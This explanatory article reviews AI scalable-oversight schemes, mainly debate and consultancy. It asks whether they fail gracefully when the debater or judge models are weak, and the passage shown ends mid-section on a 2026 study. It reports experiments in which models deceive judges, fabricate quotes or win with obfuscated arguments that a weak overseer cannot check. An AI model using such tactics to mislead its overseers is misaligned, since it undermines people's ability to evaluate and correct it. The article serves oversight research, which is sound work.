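# How AI oversight schemes behave when the models in them are weak

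## What does it mean for an oversight scheme to fail gracefully?

Training AI systems requires people to judge the systems' work, and more and more of that work is too hard for people to judge well. Scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research, addresses this problem by giving a weaker supervisor some help, usually from other AI models, so that the supervisor can assess a system more capable than itself. In debate, the best known of these methods, two models argue in front of the supervisor. In other methods, a model writes critiques, takes over parts of the evaluation, or predicts where the supervisor's opinion will end up. Each method comes with an argument for why it should work when the helping models are good, but what happens when they are poor is a separate question. That question matters in practice because it is always possible, and cheaper, to give the supervisor no help at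 all.

### Plain feedback and where it runs out

In the less demanding option, a person looks at what an AI system did and rates it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes how developers use these ratings in training. A second model, the reward model, learns from the person's feedback to predict how that person would rate new behaviour. The system in training, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. Both processes run at the same time, so the person can correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. The person has to rate only some of what the agent does, and can do so without knowing how to do the task, as long as they can recognise a good result.

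The judge here is the person or model whose verdict is used as the label or the reward. An assistant is any model that gives the judge arguments, critiques, partial evaluations or prices. Plain feedback is the verdict the judge reaches from the task and the answer alone, without an assistant.

Plain feedback assumes, as Leike and colleagues state, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They also list cases where an unaided person cannot evaluate the outcome, because the material is too technical (machine code), too complex (a corporate network, a folded protein) or too slow to show its effects (a new gene released into an ecosystem). In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make the same point by grouping tasks according to what a person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn these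 by imitation. Other tasks are beyond a person's ability, but the person can still recognise success, as when a robot does a backflip. In the hardest tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A model that points out flaws helps only partly, because its criticism may also be wrong in a way the person doesn't notice.

### Four ways of helping the judge

In debate, two models see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that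 an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Bob had been too weak a debater to know about the expedited service, Alice would have talked the judge out of the better answer, which the judge had already reached without help. Debate assumes that the debaters can find the decisive rebuttal and that the judge can assess the last statement.

Consultancy is mostly used as a comparison for debate. One model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and no opponent points out its errors, so the judge must do all the checking. In some set-ups this is almost the same as plain feedback. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), consultancy verdicts depend entirely on the judge's own classification of the answer.

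In critique-assisted labeling, a model lists flaws in an answer before a labeler rates it. The scheme assumes that the model finds real flaws and that the labeler can check a flaw once it is pointed out. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared labelers' ratings of model-written answers with and without this help. With critiques, the share of inputs on which labelers found something to criticise rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The critiques changed verdicts, but lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, and the comparison with plain feedback depends on accuracy.

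Recursive reward modeling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, trains assistants in stages. The user trains a first agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided. That agent helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, each a narrower job than writing the book. The scheme requires that evaluation stay easier than production at every level and that the assistants' mistakes not grow from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes would grow.

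Market making uses a forecast where the other schemes use a verdict. *AI safety via market making* describes a version in which one model predicts what the judge will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model is rewarded for producing an argument that moves this prediction as far as possible. The first model updates its prediction in response, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The developers then keep the predictor and discard the arguer. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a variant closer to an ordinary market, in which several models buy and sell claims at prices posted by an automated market maker, and the price settles on a collective estimate.

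Market making assumes that the arguer can find every consideration that would change the judge's mind, and that the judge will reach the right conclusion after seeing them. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* points out that the second assumption demands more of the judge than debate does, since a debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better. The commenter gives the example of adding N numbers when each argument may combine only two of them. Debaters can keep narrowing the dispute to the part of the sum they disagree about, so the length of the transcript only needs to grow with the logarithm of N. In market making, the judge has to see the whole sum worked through, so the transcript grows in proportion to N.

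### Where the question comes from

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) introduced three terms for describing whether a safety proposal still works when the AI in it becomes more or less capable. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to get around it. It is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being sufficiently powerful. It is robust to relative scale if it does not depend on the parts of the system being about equally powerful.

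Garrabrant wrote that a designer can't really keep a system working as its capability drops, but can perhaps "make sure it fails gracefully". His essay's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts on those predictions. With perfect predictions, it takes only actions that people would approve. With poorer ones, the errors may multiply, because the design stacks many predicted people on top of each other. The system can then end up pursuing what looks like a random goal, which is worse than becoming less useful. In a comment under the essay, the reader adamShimi summarized scaling up and scaling down by asking whether a proposal breaks in the limit of optimality and whether it works only in that limit.

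*Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the London AI company Conjecture, develops the question of scaling down further than Garrabrant had. Its author had initially seen the idea as a complaint against people whose solutions worked in the limit, at a time when nobody had a solution that came close to doing so. The author later came to see it as a test for any argument of the form "this would be enough, if we did it perfectly". For instance, some researchers have held that the alignment problem reduces to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because full insight into a model's thinking would expose every problem before it did damage. That argument requires interpretability to be complete or nearly so. If the tools are very good but miss something that bears on safety, the argument gives no assurance.

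The same test applies to oversight schemes. Irving and colleagues prove, in an analogy with complexity theory, that debate with optimal play can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, even if the judge only has time for fairly simple checks. Direct judging reaches only the class NP, which researchers believe to be much smaller. The theorem assumes optimal play, so it doesn't cover debaters who miss one rebuttal in five. Irving and colleagues treat the usefulness of debate with real models and people as an empirical question.

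One reader replied to Garrabrant that scaling up was the more interesting worry. The reader saw no strong reason for concern about scaling down if a developer can verify by experiment that a component is well above the capability level at which the whole system would fail. This is a fair point, and the capability of some components is easy enough to measure. For example, a developer can plant bugs in a program and count how many the critic finds. But the developer also needs to know the level at which the system fails, which is what experiments with weak models are meant to find. People also want oversight schemes for tasks on which nobody can verify the answer, so a developer has to measure capability on easier tasks and hope that the result carries over.

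### A weak assistant, a weak judge, or a bad match

A weak assistant can overlook the flaw that matters, report one that does not exist, or argue for the wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Even a competent judge may then have worse information to work with than the question alone.

A weak judge's own verdicts are less often right, so an assistant has more room to help. But it is also likely to be worse at telling good advice from bad, so the assistant can do more damage. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

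A scheme can also fail because the assistant and the judge are mismatched, though each might be adequate with a different partner. Garrabrant illustrates relative scale with a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first is much stronger than the second, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. The same can happen when an assistant argues far better than its judge can check, or when a skilled debater faces a clumsy one. adamShimi doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as the other two cases, since parts that go through the same kind of training should end up with similar power. Another reader worried that training might improve one side faster than the other in games where the two sides have different jobs. Critique and market making are both games of this type. One form of the mismatch can be measured by the critic–judge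 gap, which is the critic's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones minus the unaided judge's.

Most experiments on these schemes use a small model as the judge. Plain feedback then means the small model's unaided verdict, and the results measure how much the scheme improved on it. The practice goes back to the first debate experiment, in which Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports language-model judges' accuracy before and after an exchange, so the baseline and the assisted verdict come from the same judge.

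A model's unaided verdict changes with the wording of its instructions, which makes it a less reliable baseline. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the original prompt made the judge more aggressively skeptical of answers than the critic's prompt made the critic. This hurt the judge's solo performance and made debate look better by comparison. With a simpler prompt and a judge of 35 billion parameters, the advantage of debate over consultancy was 0.073 on macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that gives each class of answer equal weight. The advantage was larger under the original prompt partly because that prompt had lowered the baseline. Results for model judges also may not apply to people, as the title of the paper on human and model judges makes clear.

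### A yardstick

Net benefit is the accuracy of judgments under a scheme minus their accuracy under plain feedback. A scheme fails gracefully if, as its models get weaker, net benefit falls to about zero and no lower. It fails harmfully if net benefit becomes negative, which means the judge would have done better without the scheme.

A small calculation helps to see what separates the two outcomes. It is an illustration with invented numbers and models no particular scheme. Take a yes/no question. The unaided judge is right with probability p, and the assistant, independently, with probability q. If they agree, the judge's answer stands. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and there are two cases:

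- The judge is wrong and the assistant right, which happens with probability (1 − p)q. The judge switches at rate a, and every switch is a gain.
- The judge is right and the assistant wrong, which happens with probability p(1 − q). The judge switches at rate b, and every switch is a loss.

So net benefit = (1 − p)qa − p(1 − q)b.

If the judge follows good and bad advice equally often (a = b), the expression simplifies to a(q − p). The scheme then helps when the assistant is more accurate than the judge and hurts when it is less accurate. How often the judge follows advice affects only the size of the effect.

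With p = 0.7, q = 0.6 and a = b = 0.5, the judge is wrong and the assistant right on 18% of questions. Half of those become gains, which adds 9 points. The judge is right and the assistant wrong on 28%, and half of those become losses, which subtracts 14 points. Accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. If the judge instead switches on only a fifth of the questions where it is right and the assistant is wrong, so that b = 0.2, the losses shrink to 5.6 points and accuracy rises from 70% to 73.4%. The assistant improves the judge's verdicts despite being less accurate than the judge, because its errors are mostly ones the judge can see through.

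The table keeps the judge at 70% and weakens the assistant step by step, down to a coin toss.

| Assistant's accuracy (q) | Judge's accuracy with help, a = b = 0.5 | Judge's accuracy with help, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 75% | 79.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 76.3% |
| 60% | 65% | 73.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 70.5% |

The undiscerning judge in the middle column ends up ten points below plain feedback, which is a harmful failure. The discerning judge in the right column fails gracefully, dropping almost exactly to the unaided 70%. As long as good advice is at least as persuasive as bad advice, the scheme does harm only if the adviser is worse and the judge cannot tell when to ignore it.

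The formula also determines how well the judge must distinguish good advice from bad. Net benefit is positive when a/b is greater than p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q). If the judge is 70% accurate and the assistant 60%, the judge must be more than about 1.6 times as likely to follow good advice as bad. If the assistant is only 50% accurate, the threshold rises to about 2.3. A judge who ignores all advice, so that a and b are both zero, avoids any harm from the assistant but also gets no benefit from a strong one.

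The proviso about persuasiveness matters because bad advice might be more convincing than good advice, for example if the assistant's training rewarded it for winning the judge over. With p = 0.6, q = 0.7, a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the assistant is now more accurate than the judge, but the judge's accuracy still falls from 60% to 57.6%. This is the mismatch case, and making the assistant more accurate does not fix it if the same training also makes its errors more persuasive.

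An assistant that hurts a strong judge can help a weaker one. The 60% assistant lowered the undiscerning 70% judge's score by five points, but it would raise the score of an equally undiscerning judge who starts at 55% by two and a half. Two experiments with the same assistant can therefore give opposite results on whether a scheme helps, with no error in either, if one used a weaker judge.

Treating the assistant's and judge's errors as independent is a simplification. Real errors are not independent, least of all when the models share a base model, as the critic and judge did in part of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. If the assistant and judge tend to err on the same questions, they disagree less often, which reduces the chances for gain and for loss by the same amount. When a = b, the net benefit is unchanged, but the discerning judge loses part of the advantage. The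 yes/no format is another simplification, and it makes the judge's task harder. Leike and colleagues give it as a case where evaluating an answer is no easier than producing one, unless the answer comes with an explanation.

Gains and losses can cancel in real data too. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, model judges' accuracy went from 51.5% to 48% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But judges who began with mostly correct beliefs fell from 92% to 75%, while those who began with mostly mistaken ones rose from 11% to 21%. Debate between positions on the same sub-topic also changed overall accuracy little, from 52.27% to 50.75%, but its effects on the two groups were reversed. The well-informed judges improved slightly, from 91.41% to 93.43%, and the misinformed ones got worse, from 13.13% to 8.08%.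 Although consultancy's net effect was close to zero, it moved many judges in both directions, so its effect on a different mix of judges would depend heavily on how many were right to begin with.

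## Does debate still help when the debaters are weak?

Debate should favour the truth because a false answer commits its defender to further false claims, and an opponent can follow these until one is simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over how many prime numbers lie in a range. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must then split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of those counts must also be wrong. She claims four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two (11 and 13). Her opponent, Bob, challenges the upper half. Alice splits her three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count. Two rounds later Alice has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge may not know how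 many primes there are below 16 but can see that 15 is three times five, so Bob wins.

The judge's work stays small even when the question is large, because each round halves the range. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that, for any problem debate can decide, the judge need only inspect a number of places in the transcript that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. The debaters in the proof have unlimited computing power.

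The debaters therefore do nearly all the work, and Bob has to be right every time. If he points to the range from 8 to 11, where Alice's count is correct, she can tell the truth from then on and win with a false answer. Suppose the debate takes k steps, and at each step Bob independently has probability r of picking a half that Alice has miscounted. He then exposes the lie with probability r^k. For numbers below 16, k is 4, and a Bob who is right 90% of the time wins 66% of debates. For a range of about a billion numbers, k is 30, and the same Bob wins only 4%. Even if he is right 99% of the time, he wins just 74%. An honest but careless Alice has a similar problem, since she may give the correct total and then miscount a half, which leaves Bob a real error to attack.

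Weak debaters make mistakes whether they are honest or lying, so a debate between two of them may be decided by who makes the first mistake. In this strict form of debate, the judge rules only on the final claim, and the judge's own opinion about the original question doesn't count. If both debaters make mistakes equally often, the verdict is right half the time. A judge who would be right 70% of the time alone is then 20 percentage points less accurate with a debate.

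Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Two weak debaters could then report that they cannot settle the question, and the developer could fall back on plain feedback. But this also depends on the debaters' skill. Irving and colleagues point out that one debater may falsely claim to know something while the other is unable to win by saying so, and the developer may never notice.

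### Debaters with limited computing power

Besides making occasional mistakes, debaters with limited computing power can lose to obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, one of them wrong, and nobody can find the wrong one in a reasonable time. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument fails. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, the opponent of such an argument "can do no better than random guessing". If the argument has a hundred steps, a guess finds the flaw one time in a hundred, and otherwise the judge checks a sound step and finds no error. Strong debaters face this problem too, but less obscure arguments are enough to confuse weaker debaters.

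Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed two forms of debate that reduce the computation honest play requires. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, which grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and a dishonest debater gains no advantage from using exponentially more. Prover-estimator debate (2025) addresses obfuscated arguments and aims to reduce the risk that a persuasive argument wins because it is hard to evaluate. Neither design makes a language model debate well, since a small model can have enough computing power to work out that 15 is not prime and still get it wrong. Experiments are needed to show how much harm such mistakes do in practice.

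### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The best-known early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters could read the whole text, usually a science-fiction story, while the judge had little or no access to it and relied on what the debaters said and quoted. This difference in access stood in for a difference in ability.

This design makes harm from debate hard to detect. On a question with two possible answers, a judge who has not read the story can only guess, so plain feedback is right about half the time. Even a clumsy debater who quotes one relevant line adds information. Debate would lower accuracy below that baseline only if the debaters misled the judge more often than they informed it.

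In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two debate experiments with people as debaters and judges. Each side had one turn in one experiment and two in the other, and the judges had 90 seconds with the story being debated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy compared with judging without the arguments. The debaters were people who had read the story, so the result shows that short debates can fail to help even when the debaters are not especially weak.

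Longer debates between practised debaters did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates, against 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

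The transcripts suggest several reasons. GPT-4 offered less than half as much new quoted material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, against 3% for people. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments at 1.6 on a five-point scale, against 2.5 for people. GPT-4's weakness also made consultancy look better. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

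Michael and colleagues had no group of unaided judges, but they asked each judge for a probability before the arguments began. In 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, so unaided judges would have been right about half the time. Judges of GPT-4's debates were right much more often, even though debate lost its advantage over consultancy with such weak debaters.

The results look less favourable once the judges' confidence is included. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Answering 50-50 at the start scores −1. The average was −0.89 after human debates and −1.20 after GPT-4's, so the judges of GPT-4's debates would have scored better on average by answering 50-50 at the start. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of the shortfall. These judges chose the right answer more often than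 chance, but they were overconfident, and confident mistakes lower a logarithmic score sharply. A judge who is always 95% confident but right only 78% of the time averages about −1.01 before any penalty for extra rounds.

Michael and colleagues hoped that debate would fail gracefully, with judges at least remaining uncertain when a debate became too complicated to follow. But they found judges overconfident at the top of the confidence scale in every condition, including the human debates.

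### More skilled debaters, more accurate judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built 20 debaters of different skill levels from four language models, for example by having a model write several drafts and picking the most persuasive. The debaters played a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and received Elo ratings, as chess players do. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself, and the researchers measured how often the judge chose the right answer.

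Judges were less accurate when the debaters had lower ratings. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer than the incorrect one, but this advantage shrank as their skill fell. Weaker debaters also used fake or repeated quotes more often. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the most common cause of error was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotes.

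"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" directly measured how accurate judges were without help, which Michael and colleagues did not. Model judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% of the time, and people 60%. Consultancy raised this baseline to 54% and 78%, and debate raised it to 76% and 88%. These figures come from the strong end of the range tested, where GPT-4-Turbo chose the best of 16 drafts. In the rating results, judges' accuracy falls towards the baseline as debaters weaken, but the study does not report weak debaters pushing it below the baseline.

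The choice of baseline matters because consultancy works better when the consultant is weaker. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for persuasiveness mainly improved the arguments for wrong answers, so the judge was less accurate with more skilled consultants. Replacing strong models with weak ones therefore makes the judge less accurate in debate but more accurate in consultancy. A study that compares only these two methods can find that debate between weak models does worse than consultancy, even when both are still well above plain feedback.

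The debaters in these experiments also had a quote-checking tool that may not exist elsewhere. It marked each quote as verified if it matched the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotes. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotes and left only arguments, because models defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. An honest debater too weak to explain why a claim is false can still win by quoting the line that contradicts it, but only if such a line exists and the judge can trust the quote.

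### Is it the opponent that helps?

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a much smaller debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on transcripts of earlier debates, then trained it to win debates against itself before a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge. Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. The fully trained debater quoted nearly twice as much from the story as the version trained only on transcripts. A consultant trained the same way also became more convincing, but the judge did not become more accurate. The consultant also used fewer quotes as training went on.

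To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three kinds of consultancy:

- With one consultant arguing for one side, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the judge assessed a consultant for each side separately and the researchers averaged the results, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants side by side, although neither had seen the other's argument, accuracy was 75%.

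Debate reached 77% accuracy. One-round debates, in which nobody can reply, were as accurate as two-round ones. So most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides, and little if any came from the debaters answering each other. Either these debaters were too weak to refute each other properly, or the judge made little use of their refutations.

The group's preliminary experiments at New York University gave similar results. They used single-round debates among 16 debaters of varying skill, built from Llama 2 and Mixtral models. The judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, but it rose almost identically when the judge read two consultants side by side. Such an increase therefore does not establish that opposition helps, since better debaters also write better speeches. In the later work, with longer debates and more training, the increase appeared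 for debate but not for consultancy, so opposition may have some effect through training.

Arnesen and colleagues did not test an unaided judge. The closest available comparison is the 48% accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured for unaided model judges on similar questions. By that comparison, debate between 8-billion-parameter models does far better than plain feedback. However, these judges had not read the story, so the result does not show how weak debaters affect a judge who can see the evidence and already has a reasonable opinion.

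### Five pairings on code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers debate between weak debaters. The judge sees the whole problem and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. The problems are programming tasks, where hidden tests determine whether an answer is correct, and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

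One model, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, assesses the answer and argues for or against it. Neither is required to argue against its own assessment. Each side argues in two rounds, and the judge, a weaker model, gives a verdict on the proposer's answer. The consultancy condition leaves out the critic. In a third condition, called "opening-only consultancy" in the paper, the judge sees only the problem and the answer, which is the same as plain feedback.

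The main results are in macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct answers and another for incorrect answers. For correct answers, precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that were right, recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The F1 for incorrect answers is calculated the same way, using the judge's rejections. Macro-F1 gives a low score to judges that approve everything, which matters because hearing only the proposer made judges more inclined to agree with it. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

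Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and had no advantage in the other two. In one of the three, the Qwen pairing with the larger models, the gain falls to 7 points under the simpler judge prompt. The table also gives the critic–judge gap and the net benefit over plain feedback in terms of accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts. All figures are percentage points, and the sets of questions differ slightly between conditions.

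| Debater and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy (macro-F1) | Critic–judge gap (accuracy) | Net benefit of debate (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +15.1 | +17.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +15.1 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +11.1 | +9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −3.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1.5 | +2.7 |

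The net benefit is large when the critic is much better than the unaided judge and close to zero otherwise. On the two pairings without a gain, weak critics brought the judge back to roughly the level of plain feedback. Debate therefore seemed to do no harm there, but the experiment could not reliably detect effects on macro-F1 smaller than about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 points for the small Qwen pairing, so a modest harm might have gone unnoticed.

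### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Being better at the task was not enough to make a debater a useful critic. In every pairing, the debater solved more problems than the judge. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems, and its smaller judge solved 59%. But when they had to decide whether a given answer was right, gpt-oss-120B was correct 80% of the time as critic, while the judge was correct 83% of the time on its own. Every debater was also better at checking answers than at producing them, so that difference did not predict where debate would help either. Of the measures the researchers compared, only the gap between the debater's accuracy as critic and the judge's accuracy on its own separated the three pairings where debate helped from the two where it did not.

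The second condition they identify is that the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which this worked in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n connected nodes, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. When Qwen3.5-35B judged alone, it tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked through an example with three nodes and a requested sum of 3, saw that the sum could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

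In one case from the gpt-oss pairing, the judge rejected a correct objection from the critic. The proposer's program failed when its input was zero, and the critic named that input. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly listed the program as having a special rule for zero, and it dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. On the three successful pairings, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases, whatever the format. On the other two, judges checked less often when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% of the time when it saw only the answer, 31% of the time in full debates, and 16% of the time when it saw only the critic's opening statement. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge checked 61%, 53% and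 25% of the time in the same three conditions. No person verified Opus's labels, but a fall from 67% to 16% is too large for a few mislabelled transcripts to explain.

A judge that stops checking and adopts a poor critic's opinion should do worse than it would alone. Under the formula for net benefit, a judge that always followed the critic would gain or lose exactly the critic–judge gap. The three successful judges came close to this, with macro-F1 scores within 3 points of their critics'. If the gpt-oss judge had followed its critic as closely, it would have lost about 3.5 points of accuracy. Instead, it lost 0.2 points in full debates and 1.3 when it saw only the critic's opening. These differences are small, but they suggest that the judge's failure to adopt the critic's verdicts partly protected it. The same judge would presumably have missed much of the benefit of a better critic.

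The weakest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, also objected to correct answers, a mistake the strong critics mostly avoided. It did so in 10.7% of cases on programming tasks, compared with under 2% for critics on the logic puzzles. Such objections can look convincing. One critic in the larger Qwen pairing traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updated a counter, and reported that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that does not run or trace the program itself has little basis for deciding who is right.

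The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether a large gap would help a judge who does not check, or whether careful checking would make up for a small gap. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, as Elasky and colleagues note, and general capability might explain part of the pattern.

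### More argument did not help

The original case for debate rests on successive replies that narrow a dispute. In these experiments the replies made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first statement did as well as judges who saw the full debate, and the two groups' verdicts agreed 94% to 99% of the time. Rebuttals didn't make the other two pairings succeed either. Together with the results of Arnesen and colleagues, this means that the gains so far come mostly from a second opinion. They are little evidence about whether weak debaters could carry out a long exchange like the one about prime numbers, where a single mistake loses the debate.

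Extra argument without a critic hurt the weakest judge. Because debate uses more computation than consultancy, the researchers ran a preliminary test in which two consultants each defended their own answer. The second consultant made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing. For Qwen3.5-35B and its 4-billion-parameter judge, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 with one consultant to 0.638 with two. Debate scored almost exactly the same as one consultant on this pairing. Plain accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the second consultant, which could be due to chance.

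The worst figure for debate comes from an earlier experiment by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The false-positive rate, the share of answers marked wrong by the tests that judges endorsed, was 30% under plain feedback and 90% under debate. The researchers attribute this to faults in the tasks, and their later review found at least one problem in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates from 1 to 10 January with both ends included, which makes ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, so the verdict counted as an error. Some of the 90% therefore reflects bad labels, and a repeat on the corrected tasks would show how much of the increase remains.

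## Does debate still help when the judge is weak?

Judging a debate takes less skill than debating. Almost anyone can settle a dispute once it has narrowed to whether 15 is prime, for example. But the judge still has to follow the exchange and tell a decisive objection from a distraction, and a judge who cannot do that may end up less accurate than before the debate. Accuracy can fall further for a judge who can see the whole question than for one who has not read the story being debated and starts out guessing.

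### Four judges of different strength

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an early broad comparison, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind had copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, debate two-choice questions from nine datasets. The judges were Gemma 7B, the weakest; GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were roughly equal; and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On three datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth combined text with images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

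Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Whether judges were also more accurate with debate than on their own depended on the judge and on how much the judge could see.

| Judge | Debate against judge alone, article hidden | Debate against judge alone, nothing hidden |
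|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate made Gemma 7B less accurate than it was on its own. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments. But a judge that learned nothing and kept its own answers would have matched its unaided score, so the debates must have led Gemma to abandon some correct answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 also lost accuracy, although it was the strongest judge. Its debaters were copies of itself, so they probably had little to add.

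Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning displaced the better reasoning in the debate. But Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped judges who checked the critic's claims, so the value of checking may depend on how well the judge can do it.

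In a further comparison, the consultant argued for whichever answer it believed, which was the right one 84% of the time on questions with nothing hidden. The weaker judges were more accurate when they heard this consultant alone than when it faced an opponent. An opponent helped them catch the consultant's errors but also talked them out of its correct answers, which were much more common. A weak judge can therefore score well by always agreeing with a reliable adviser, but it then approves the adviser's mistakes too.

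### People and models as judges of the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, used both people and models as judges, whereas Kenton and colleagues used no human judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. For each of 100 sub-topics, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate, so the first choice serves as plain feedback.

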